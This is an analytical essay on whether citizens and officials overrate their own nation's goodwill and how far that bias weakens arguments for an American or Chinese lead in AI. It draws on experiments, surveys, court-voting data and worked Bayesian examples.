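In 2025, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy presented evidence that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. This is a reason to doubt that a large lead in AI would make a state feel safer and therefore more generous.

In a July 2021 study, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance of the neighbour eventually using its weapons against them. Some respondents led a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme if they attacked. Others led a country of similar power, with a 10 per cent chance of success. Respondents leading the stronger country rated the neighbour as more threatening, by about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. The effect was larger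 among people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

A second experiment, with 1,434 Americans in May 2024, added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with that group, leaders of the stronger country were more likely to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, more confident in their assessment, and much more willing to attack.

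Their willingness to attack is easy to explain, because an attack was far more likely to work. Their stronger belief that the neighbour was hostile is more surprising, because a weak country next to a strong one has an obvious defensive reason to want a bomb. If anything, respondents should have suspected it less. Pomeroy argues that powerful people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and pay less attention to information about others.

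His evidence for this mechanism is weaker than his evidence for the effect. He counted it as one sign of intuitive thinking if people agreed that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. But anyone with a 90 per cent chance of success has good reason to agree, however carefully they think. People may also have decided to attack and only then persuaded themselves that the neighbour deserved it.

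Pomeroy next looked for the same pattern among people closer to power. He reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite in Moscow, including officials, legislators, security service personnel, journalists, academics and businesspeople. Those who thought Russia had gained influence and military strength under Vladimir Putin were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. The link held when Pomeroy accounted for military service and membership of the ruling party.

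The Russian result is only a correlation. Russian state media had long told audiences both that the country was recovering its strength and that hostile powers surrounded it, and people who believed one message may also have believed the other. Even so, it's striking that people who were more confident in Russia's power were also more afraid of Ukraine, a much weaker country that Russia invaded two years later.

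Pomeroy also examined 300 volumes of US foreign policy documents from the Cold War, many of them once secret. A computer model estimated how closely words were related from how often they appeared near each other. Words for American strength were more closely related to words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats than words for American weakness were. At a meeting of the National Security Council in March 1970, for example, President Nixon described the United States as the strongest nation in the world, while a defence official listed the ways in which Soviet weapons might endanger it.

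These documents are valuable because officials didn't write them for the public. But a memo that describes a threat often also discusses the forces available to meet it, so references to strength and threat could appear together even if neither feeling caused the other.

If the effect is real, a state that gains a large lead could do more harm to foreigners without caring any less about them. Suppose it gives foreigners half the weight it gives its own citizens (w = 0.5). Its officials are considering sabotaging a rival's computing centre, which would reduce foreigners' welfare by 10 units. If the rival is planning an attack that would reduce the welfare of the state's own citizens by 100 units, the sabotage would prevent it. With these values, the officials should go ahead if they think an attack is more than 5 per cent likely. If a feeling of power raises their estimate from 3 to 8 per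 cent, they will order the sabotage even though w hasn't changed.

A lead might still make its holder feel safer overall. Pomeroy's experiments kept the actual danger at 10 per cent, but a state might use its lead to reduce the danger to 1 per cent, and the relief could easily outweigh a small increase in suspicion. The experiments also covered only nuclear weapons and one hypothetical neighbour. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a lead alone would make a state relaxed and generous. Pomeroy notes that more than a quarter of all US military interventions took place after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal, though it may have intervened so often simply because nobody could stop it.

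### Whether elites differ from the public

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer gathered 162 pairs of results in which researchers had given the same experimental treatment to political elites and to the public. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. He was testing an objection that critics often raise against psychological research on foreign policy, that elites make the important decisions while researchers study students and ordinary citizens.

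He also examined 12 waves of foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. Elites and the public held different opinions, but much of the difference came from the kinds of people in each group rather than from expertise. Elites tend to have more education, for instance, and may hold the same opinions as equally educated people who have never worked in government.

The two groups are similar on average, but a particular bias could still be stronger in one of them. Kertzer's collection covered many kinds of political decision, and elites might be better at resisting national favouritism than at resisting other errors, or worse, since people who choose to serve a state may be unusually attached to it.

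Experience in office doesn't seem to make officials' judgments much more alike. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) studied members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. How credible these politicians found another state's signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

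Leaders rarely decide alone, so others might correct their mistakes. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues tested this in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022). One of the biases they studied was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. Groups showed this and other hawkish biases as strongly as individuals did, whether or not the group had a leader with authority over the rest. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people.

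A later experiment, *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less after receiving new information. Officials who meet as a group may therefore find it hard to correct a wrong first impression of a rival.

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer, Joshua Busby and colleagues, compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. This error is unflattering to the nation, so elites don't err in their country's favour on every question.

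Some evidence on elites is more encouraging. The Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015), which used surveys of elites and the public in both countries, found that people who strongly believed their own country was exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. It also suggests that Chinese officials who hold this belief could still respond well to credible reassurance from the United States.

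*The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation* (Baker, 2019) uses interviews with former US officials to argue that key American officials had developed a capacity for empathy that helped reduce tension with Iran. If so, some officials do learn to see their country as a rival sees it. But former officials have reason to remember their own side as understanding, and a group-serving bias would affect this kind of judgment.

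There is little direct evidence on officials. The Chinese and American experiments tested the public, and the Russian survey mixed officials with other prominent people. The Cold War documents contain more evidence about perceived threats than about American goodwill. None of this research compares how serving officials rate their own country's treatment of foreigners with how officials elsewhere rate it. There is even less evidence here on the executives and engineers at AI companies, who might control much of a national lead. The best reason to expect the bias among officials is indirect, namely that they resemble the public in most other respects researchers have tested.

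### Rhetoric, real aggressors and secret information

Officials who praise their country's virtue may not mean it. A president who says publicly that his nation acts only for the common good may be trying to reassure allies or win an election. Dulles may have had similar motives when he made his remark about Khrushchev, since he was secretary of state at the time. Public speeches are therefore poor evidence of what officials believe, and private sources such as Reagan's diary are better.

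This reply weakens the evidence that officials are biased, but it doesn't help the goodwill premise much. Officials' assurances about how their country would use an AI lead are unreliable if they sincerely overrate the country, and also if the assurances are only rhetoric. A government may exaggerate goodwill it really has, but then the evidence for that goodwill has to come from its conduct.

Another reply is that some rivals really are aggressive, and a state that blames every confrontation on misunderstanding could fail to defend itself. Poles who saw Russia as an aggressor in July 2022, for example, were not failing to empathize. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes a greedy state from an insecure one. The usual policy towards a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and clear resolve. The same policy may frighten an insecure state into arming further, so officials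 need to know which kind they face.

Suspicion can be a reasonable precaution between countries, as it is between strangers, because a country that misplaces its trust may lose its independence. Pomeroy doesn't claim that inflated threat perception leads to worse decisions. But if the precaution is a nuclear alert or an attack on a rival's infrastructure, a false alarm could do as much harm as misplaced trust.

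A rival's aggression doesn't establish the home country's goodwill either, since both states could be greedy. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* questions whether China and the United States have defensive intentions. If neither does, each government is right to fear the other and wrong only about its own intentions. An impartialist could still prefer the less greedy of the two, but each side's fear of the other wouldn't show which one that is.

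Officials' access to secret information is perhaps the best reason to trust them over the public. They read intercepted messages, meet foreign leaders and know what their own government has decided to do. Unlike ordinary citizens, they can often say with confidence that a rumour is false or that a rival is bluffing.

But access doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Abbe gives the example of the American-led occupation authority in Iraq, which purged senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party in 2003 because it assumed they were loyal to Saddam Hussein. The purge made it much harder to build a stable government. People may join a ruling party to advance their careers rather than out of loyalty, and Abbe warns that Americans could make the same mistake about Chinese soldiers who join the Communist Party.

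Inside knowledge can also contribute to the error Butterfield described. In November 1983, NATO's commanders knew that Able Archer was an exercise, while a Soviet officer watching it had to infer that. The more certain officials are of their own plans, the harder it may be for them to imagine how those plans look to someone who can't read them. Officials also can't learn from their secret files what future governments would do with a lead.

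## Where the claim of national goodwill enters arguments for an AI lead

Anyone who says a decisive national lead in AI would be good for the world has to make some claim about the leading government's intentions, or about what would restrain it, because nobody knows what a future government would do with such a lead. In the best-known American texts, this claim takes a sentence or two, usually among long passages about chips, military power and China. Other advocates of an American lead make no such claim, because they want the lead to benefit Americans.

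### Wanting the lead for one's own country

President Trump has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and is in a race for global dominance, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). His administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan has the same goal. A White House spokesman said that year that the president works on behalf of Americans and nobody else, which, taken literally, means a w of zero.

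An argument for a national AI lead can avoid the goodwill premise by saying that a government owes more to its own citizens than to anyone else. Many people think this, so the position is respectable, though someone who argues this way may still be biased about other things, such as how dangerous the rival is. But the argument gives a Brazilian or a Kenyan no reason to want an American lead, and its author can't add that the lead would be best for the world without relying on the goodwill premise.

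Much of the American public may want the lead for national reasons too. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Only 7 per cent expected AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and 51 per cent expected AI to widen it. So at least about five in six of those who thought American leadership very important did not expect AI to help poor countries catch up. They may still have thought that poor countries would gain something, or would do worse under a Chinese lead, since Pew didn't ask about either.

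### What the leader would do after winning

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expects it to give whoever has it first a military advantage large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The argument assumes American goodwill once it is clear that the United States will win. At that point, he wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share "the peaceful benefits of superintelligence".

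Aschenbrenner gives a selfish reason for making the offer: a desperate rival might otherwise attack. He also cites the precedent of nuclear weapons, where the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an agreement not to spread the bomb. But by his account, the winner would eventually be able to crush any attack with few losses. From then on, the guarantee would depend on American goodwill or whatever else still restrained the government. Aschenbrenner himself warns that anyone will find it hard to resist using such power.

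Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from a more openly impartialist position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes of the dignity and equality "that we owe to every human being on earth", and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched developed countries while doing little for poor ones. He then proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would build up its military superiority. His goodwill premise is that it would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy".

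The offer is narrower than the principle, because a farmer whose government refused to back the coalition might have to wait for the new medicines until that government gave in. An impartialist could accept this if the pressure eventually brought the farmer a better government, but would have to count the wait as a harm. Amodei also doesn't take generosity for granted. He says that success against poverty isn't guaranteed and that AI companies and rich countries' policymakers will have to work for it.

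Both proposals are trades, and a trade requires little goodwill while the leader wants something in return. Suppose that sharing AI's benefits costs the leader's citizens c, is worth b to foreigners, and brings the leader s in return, such as support for its rules or a promise not to attack. A state that gives foreigners' welfare a weight of w will share if

s + wb > c.

If s is larger than c, even a state with w = 0 will share. But s is likely to fall as the lead grows, because a state that nobody can threaten needs less support from others. Once s reaches zero, the state will share only if w is greater than c/b.

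The required w may be small. Copying software or a drug design is cheap. If sharing loses the home country 2 units and gains foreigners 100, for example, any w above 0.02 is enough. Amodei also expects some benefits to spread through ordinary trade, as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa. Someone who argues this way needs to assume only a little goodwill from Americans, and could concede that they overrate their own.

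Foreigners also need the leader to leave them alone, and it may give up much more by doing so than by sharing. If a dominant state could gain 40 units by seizing another country's minerals and foreigners would lose 100, it would refrain only if w, the weight it gives foreigners' welfare relative to its own, were above 0.4. A leader that would supply foreigners with cheap medicines may therefore still seize their minerals.

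In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks those he most fears would use AI to seize or abuse power, and puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the CCP. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people. He says some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and that governments might get around the rest because AI tools need so few operators. He would still arm democracies, "carefully and within limits", because he sees no other way to resist autocracies.

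In this essay, he comes closest to a goodwill premise when he claims that a dominant coalition of the United States and its allies "would be in a position" to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. That claim is about what the coalition could do and leaves open whether it would treat outsiders well. He proposes limits on democratic governments mainly to stop them from repressing their own citizens. The international taboo he wants, under which some offensive uses of autonomous weapons would count as crimes against humanity, would protect foreigners more.

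A critic in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and of handing a terrible power to the American military. The first charge is hard to reconcile with his ranking of threats, which includes democratic governments. The second is stronger, because his remedy depends on those same governments.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". If he is right, some supporters want to benefit the world and others want to benefit their own country, though their public arguments may sound much the same. Tegmark thinks the strategy is flawed regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, so he would presumably reject it even if the coalition's goodwill were certain.

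### Four grounds for preferring one leader

Impartialists who want their own nation to lead can appeal to its good character, its institutions, its rival's faults, or its greater care over safety. Aschenbrenner's chapter has elements of all four. These arguments depend to very different degrees on the nation's goodwill toward foreigners.

**Character.** One argument for an American lead is that foreigners will do well under it because America is generous. This argument depends completely on the goodwill premise, so if Americans overrate their country's generosity, nothing else in the argument makes up for the error.

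The longer texts depend little on claims about national character. Aschenbrenner denies that he fears dictators with superintelligence just because "our values are better", and says he doesn't know what the right values are. But he also says that "we owe our peace and freedom" to American preeminence. Whether that is true depends on who "we" are. Many West Germans would have agreed during the Cold War, but an Iranian who lived through the 1953 coup probably wouldn't.

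Sometimes an author builds the premise into how they describe the choice. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits around the world, and in the other, authoritarian powers use AI to entrench themselves. He didn't include a future in which the United States leads and keeps most of the benefits.

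Aschenbrenner prefers to rely on institutions. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can correct its errors. He hopes the American constitutional tradition will let very different values flourish. A dictator with superintelligence could make one set of values permanent. If elections and divided powers prevented that, foreigners would benefit along with Americans, even if no American cared about them.

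For most other decisions, good institutions make a government do what its voters want, and foreigners can't vote. Suppose a policy would gain citizens 10 units and cost foreigners 30. A government that perfectly represented its citizens would adopt the policy if they gave foreigners less than a third of the weight they gave themselves. So the argument still needs a premise about goodwill, but now the goodwill of voters rather than their rulers. Clemens and colleagues provide a little support for this premise with their finding that people in nations with stable institutions give more to foreigners, though the people they studied were dividing small sums of money.

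A free press can also help foreigners by exposing what a government does to them. But exposure works only if voters object, and the experiments on torture and unlawful killing suggest that people are more willing to excuse such acts when their own side commits them.

A nation could also win the AI race because of its democracy and then stop being democratic, if AI lets a handful of people run a surveillance system or an army of drones, as Amodei fears.

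Someone who thinks poorly of their own government can still argue that the rival would be worse. The comparison can be about w, or about which country is more likely to do something terrible and permanent. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the second comparison, arguing that China might establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world if it reached superintelligence first. An impartialist in any country has reason to fear that.

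Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. As reasons for doubt, he lists the mass deaths under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the crackdown in Hong Kong, surveillance, censorship, the party's designs on Taiwan, and its wish for a world order centred on China. Most of this list concerns people under the party's own rule, who count as much as anyone else to an impartialist. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's use of AI for repression.

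The list is weaker evidence of how China would treat the rest of the world. The repression is a reasonable ground for suspicion, since a government that cares little for its own citizens' freedom seems unlikely to care more about other people's. But a government that respects its citizens may still treat foreigners badly. Nineteenth-century Britain had a parliament, independent courts and a lively press, but most subjects of its empire had no vote in how it governed them. An author who lists only the rival's offences leaves readers at home to judge their own country's record, and they are likely to judge it favourably.

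Of the arguments for an AI lead, the one from safety depends least on national goodwill. Aschenbrenner thinks that a government two months ahead of its rival would race on regardless of the danger, while one with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make sure its systems were under control. An AI disaster might kill people everywhere, so even a state that cared only about its own citizens would have a reason to prevent it.

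Goodwill still affects how much delay a state would accept. For example, a leading nation might have 300 million people, with 7.9 billion living elsewhere. If a delay reduced the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 300,000 citizens and 7.9 million foreigners on average. But the delay might also be as bad for citizens as a million deaths, because new cures would arrive later. If we ignore the delay's harm to foreigners, a state that gives foreigners' lives no weight (w = 0) would reject the delay. A state that gives them a tenth of the weight of citizens' lives (w = 0.1) would count the lives saved as 1.09 million and accept it.

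The argument also applies to any nation, since a two-year Chinese lead would leave just as much time for caution. Favouring the United States requires a further premise, either that it is already ahead, which is a matter of fact, or that it would be more careful, which is another flattering judgment about one's own side. Aschenbrenner offers the first and hints at the second when he suggests that China might race faster by being less cautious. Even a careful winner would still hold its power once the danger had passed, so the case for its lead would still depend on its goodwill.

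*Against Aschenbrenner*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that a national race makes anyone safer. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that governments failed to deal adequately with existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national security rather than as dangers to all humanity. The post argues that Aschenbrenner does the same, and that describing AI as a struggle between nations helps bring that struggle about. If so, arguing for a lead on safety grounds could use up the extra time the lead was supposed to provide.

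Companies can make the argument too. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that believes superintelligence is inevitable and that its own in-group, such as its company, had therefore better be the one to build it. An employee of an AI company may then need to check two flattering judgments, one about their country and one about their employer.

### China's claim to serve everyone

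The Chinese government says its approach to AI would benefit the whole world. In July 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and calls for global solidarity to make it safe and fair. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that year, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international organisation, according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

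A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organization's purpose is to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". President Xi Jinping said that AI shouldn't be a "solo performance" by one country (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

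Like the American cases for an AI lead, the Chinese case is made in the name of everyone's welfare, includes a promise to share the benefits, and describes the rival as a danger. China has portrayed American export controls on chips as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), while Amodei defends them as a way to prevent totalitarian rule.

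But in these statements on governance, China's officials conclude that nobody should dominate, rather than that China should lead, so they don't openly need the premise that China would use a lead well. Elsewhere, the State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The case for shared governance also relies on China's goodwill, though less openly, because a country that joins the new organisation is trusting China not to run the organisation for its own benefit. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and operates outside the United Nations system. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards.

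Sharing also suits a country that is behind, just as free trade suited Britain in Carr's example. Amodei, who thinks democracies should lead, places China second to the United States in AI. If China moved clearly ahead and still offered to share, the offer would be much better evidence of goodwill.

The two cases also differ over who would benefit. China's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the version on China Government Network, includes "respecting sovereignty" among its principles. This principle would reassure governments that fear American interference, but it offers little to people whose own government mistreats them. Amodei hopes that AI will help dissidents in those countries. This would be good for the dissidents if it worked, but their rulers could see it as subversion. Aschenbrenner's deal is closer to the Chinese position on this point because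 it guarantees noninterference.

Comparing a government's official statement only with essays by private citizens would be unfair. In the two official plans of July 2025, China's government makes a larger claim to benevolence than the American government, whose plan is about dominance. Such a claim is easy to make, and neither a promise to serve humanity nor an open pursuit of dominance reliably shows how a state would behave once it had the lead.

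### Whom people trust to regulate AI

No survey has asked people around the world which country would use an AI lead best. The nearest question comes from spring 2025, when Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans. The table gives the share with "a lot of" or "some" trust in each government.

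| Respondents | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted the United States, compared with a median of 36 per cent among respondents elsewhere. This self-other gap of only 8 points is smaller than the gaps in the 2026 survey about foreign policy. Americans again differed by party. The United States was trusted by 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats, the latter matching the foreign median.

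The gap is much larger when the United States is compared with China. Americans trusted their own country more than China by 31 points, while the median difference in the other 24 countries was about 7 points in favour of the United States. People trusted the United States more in 17 of those countries and China more in six, and Nigerians trusted both equally, though several of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

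In early 2025 most of these publics, like Americans, trusted the United States more than China, but by a much smaller margin. The exceptions were Israel, South Korea, India and Japan, where the margin was wider than among Americans. Israel is a close American ally, and the other three have tense relations with China, so their people may know China better or have more reason to take sides.

Trusting a country to regulate AI is also different from believing in its goodwill. Someone in Germany might expect the United States to regulate AI effectively for Americans and do nothing for Germans, or might think it well-meaning but unable to control its companies. General feelings about a country also explain many of the answers. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Miner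 and colleagues found that China had become more popular than the United States in most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2026, so the American advantage on this question may have shrunk or disappeared.

People elsewhere trusted the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. Even outside its member states, a median of 48 per cent trusted it, and Americans trusted it about as much as they trusted their own country. The EU may have benefited from not contending for the lead, since a regulator is easier to trust when people don't expect it to dominate them. An impartialist who takes these answers seriously would have to ask why the choice of leader should be limited to the United States and China.

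## How much a biased judgment should be discounted

Americans preferred the United States to China as a regulator of AI by a much wider margin than people in most other countries did. Anyone assessing an argument for a national AI lead needs to decide how much weight to give the judgment of an insider, meaning a citizen of one of the two contending countries. Probability theory offers a way to use what insiders know while discounting for their bias. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

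### Subtracting the bias

Let D be the true advantage to the world of our lead over the rival's, in arbitrary units of welfare. A negative D means that the world would do better under the rival. An insider can't observe D, and instead gives an estimate:

estimate = D + overrating of our side + underrating of the rival + noise

Noise means honest mistakes that are as likely to favour one side as the other. The two biases, overrating our own country's lead and underrating the rival's, add up because the estimate is the difference between the two ratings. Suppose each country's lead would really be worth 50 to the world, so that D, the true difference, is zero. An insider who rates ours 7 too high and the rival's 5 too low gets 57 and 45, and reports an advantage of 12. An error that raised both ratings equally, such as too much faith in governments generally, would cancel out.

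People who favour their own side don't always mark down its rivals. In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) found that judges in several disciplines gave compatriots higher marks than the rest of the panel did. Judges did not significantly penalise the gymnasts who finished just ahead of or behind a compatriot in any discipline. But a gymnastics judge may not know in advance who those gymnasts will be, whereas everyone knows who the rival is in a contest between two powers. In the Polish experiments on rocket strikes, hostility to Russia and favour to Ukraine both affected people's answers.

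Now suppose a listener starts with no reason to prefer either country. Before hearing the insider, the listener has a belief about D (their prior) that is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so they see about a two-thirds chance that D lies between −10 and 10. The insider's estimate of D is 15, and its noise also has a standard deviation of 10.

If the insider had no bias, the prior and the estimate would deserve equal weight, and the listener should expect an advantage halfway between 0 and 15, which is 7.5. If the combined bias is 12, the listener should subtract it first, leaving 3, and then halve the result to get 1.5. A listener who is unsure of the bias should trust the estimate even less. In general, for a bias of B,

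expected D = (estimate − B) × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance + bias variance)

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. If the bias has a standard deviation of 10, all three variances are 100, and the expected advantage is a third of 3, or 1.0.

Suppose also that racing would win us a lead the rival would otherwise get, but that the haste and hostility of racing would make the world 4 units worse off.

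| Treatment of the bias | Expected advantage | Chance that our lead is better | Expected gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.5 | 86% | 3.5 |
| Known to be 12 | 1.5 | 58% | −2.5 |
| About 12, standard deviation 10 | 1.0 | 55% | −3.0 |

The correction turns the advice against racing, although our lead still looks slightly better than the rival's. If the insider overrated our side by 7 but judged the rival fairly, the expected advantage would be exactly 4, and racing would break even.

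Medical statisticians correct for bias in much the same way. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain that a bias of known size shifts an estimate, while an uncertain one shifts it and widens the margin of error. They reanalysed eight studies of a treatment that protects the later babies of women with Rhesus-negative blood. Assessors used a checklist to identify possible faults in each study and gave a range for how much each fault might have changed the result. The correction almost tripled the variance of the combined estimate, but it moved the estimate about 10 per cent further from zero, so the treatment looked more effective. A bias correction can strengthen a conclusion, so its direction has to come from evidence about the particular source.

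Turner and colleagues also distinguish additive biases, which are the same size whatever the true effect, from proportional ones, which grow with it. If an insider had a proportional bias that doubled any real difference between the countries, their estimate of 15 would imply an expected advantage of 6, enough to justify racing. Proportional exaggeration also can't change which country seems better. If it were the only bias, people in both countries would tend to agree on the better leader and disagree only about the margin. Since citizens of rival powers tend to prefer their own side, at least some of the bias is probably additive.

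The listener may not even know whether an insider is biased. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes Verde's method of giving each study a probability of being biased. In the example, suppose the insider is equally likely to have a bias of 12 or no bias. An estimate as high as 15 is more likely to come from a biased insider, so hearing it raises the probability of bias to 63 per cent. The expected advantage is then 3.7, just below the cost of racing.

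### The verdict as evidence

Most people who argue for a national lead say that their country's lead would be best for the world but don't offer a number, so the listener has to decide how much weight to give that verdict. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the statistical literature, explains that in the Bayesian approach a decision-maker treats an expert as an experiment that generates data. The weight of the verdict then depends on how much more often the expert would give it if it were true than if it were false.

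Suppose insiders would say "our lead is best for the world" 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false. Hearing one insider say so would raise a listener's probability from 50 per cent to 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54 per cent. Now suppose an outsider would endorse our lead 70 per cent of the time when it is best and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. That outsider's endorsement would raise the probability from 50 to 70 per cent. It would take about five insiders to provide as much evidence, and only if they had reached their views independently. Insiders who went to the same schools and read the same newspapers have not formed their views independently, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one.

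Voting patterns at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, suggest that such unequal rates aren't far-fetched. Posner and de Figueiredo (2004) couldn't determine which side deserved to win each case, so in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* they compared judges from the states involved with other judges hearing the same cases. Sitting judges voted for their own state 49 times out of 56, or 87.5 per cent, while judges with no such tie voted for a given party 47 to 48 per cent of the time.

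If those states were in the right about half the time, rates of 95 and 80 per cent would produce that figure. Other pairs would too, but none would make the votes very informative. Even if judges always supported their own state when it was right, they must have supported it 75 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so a vote for their own state should raise an even prior that it was right only to 57 per cent. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, by Ma and Guo, again found judges favouring their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016. Patriotism may not be the whole explanation, since governments can choose reliable candidates and deny reappointment to disloyal ones. An independent essayist doesn't face that selection or pressure.

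In these calculations, the insider's endorsement never lowers the probability that our lead is best. Bias makes a verdict weaker evidence, but it does not show that the opposite is true. If insiders endorsed our lead equally often whether or not it was best, the listener should stay at 50 per cent. Their endorsement would count against our lead only if they gave it more often when it was false. That could happen in a country whose government becomes more determined to control the news as it treats foreigners worse, but someone would need to show that it does.

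An insider who rejects the expected verdict provides much better evidence. At the rates above, insiders would deny that our lead is best in 5 per cent of cases where it is and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. An insider's denial therefore lowers the probability that our lead is best from 50 to 20 per cent, while the outsider's lowers it only to 30. Myers (1998) makes a similar point about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, following Calvert's 1985 model of political advice. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader about a policy in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

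Faint praise from an insider works the same way. If the insider with a bias of 12 had estimated our advantage at only 5, the corrected expectation would be −3.5, an advantage for the rival. But the criticism has to be surprising, so when a Democrat criticises American foreign policy under a Republican president, the listener should allow for party bias as well as national bias.

### Why a survey gap isn't the size of the bias

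The survey gaps between Americans and foreigners can't be used directly as B, because they are differences in the percentage of people who gave an answer, while B measures how far a judgment is from the truth. Suppose people say that the United States considers other countries' interests whenever their private score for it is above some threshold, and that scores follow a bell curve of the same width at home and abroad. Shares of 46 and 32 per cent would then put the two average scores about 0.37 standard deviations apart. That is about 7 units if scores have a standard deviation of 20, and less than 2 units if they have one of 5. We can't tell from the survey which is closer.

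Even a gap in the right units would include any bias among foreigners. It would also concern only one country, so it wouldn't show how far insiders underrate the rival. And opinions about past foreign policy may be a poor guide to opinions about a future AI lead. Turner and colleagues call this kind of mismatch external bias and assess it separately from faults in how a study was done.

Gymnastics judging shows what is needed to measure national bias properly. Several judges mark the same routine on the same scale from 0 to 10, using a published code. Heiniger and Mercier took the panel's median mark as a stand-in for the routine's true quality, allowed for each judge's general harshness, and measured the difference that remained when judge and gymnast shared a nationality. Across 909 such marks in men's artistic gymnastics, the average bonus for compatriots was 0.43 times the typical size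 of a judge's error, rising to 0.68 for the best finalists. They found no national bias in acrobatics and trampoline.

If the bias in the worked example were 0.43 times the noise, as in gymnastics judging, it would be 4.3. Correcting for it would leave an expected advantage of about 5.4, so racing would still be worthwhile. The assumed bias of 12 is nearly three times as large. But goodwill toward foreigners is much more ambiguous than a gymnastics routine and has no published scoring code, so a larger bias than in gymnastics would be unsurprising.

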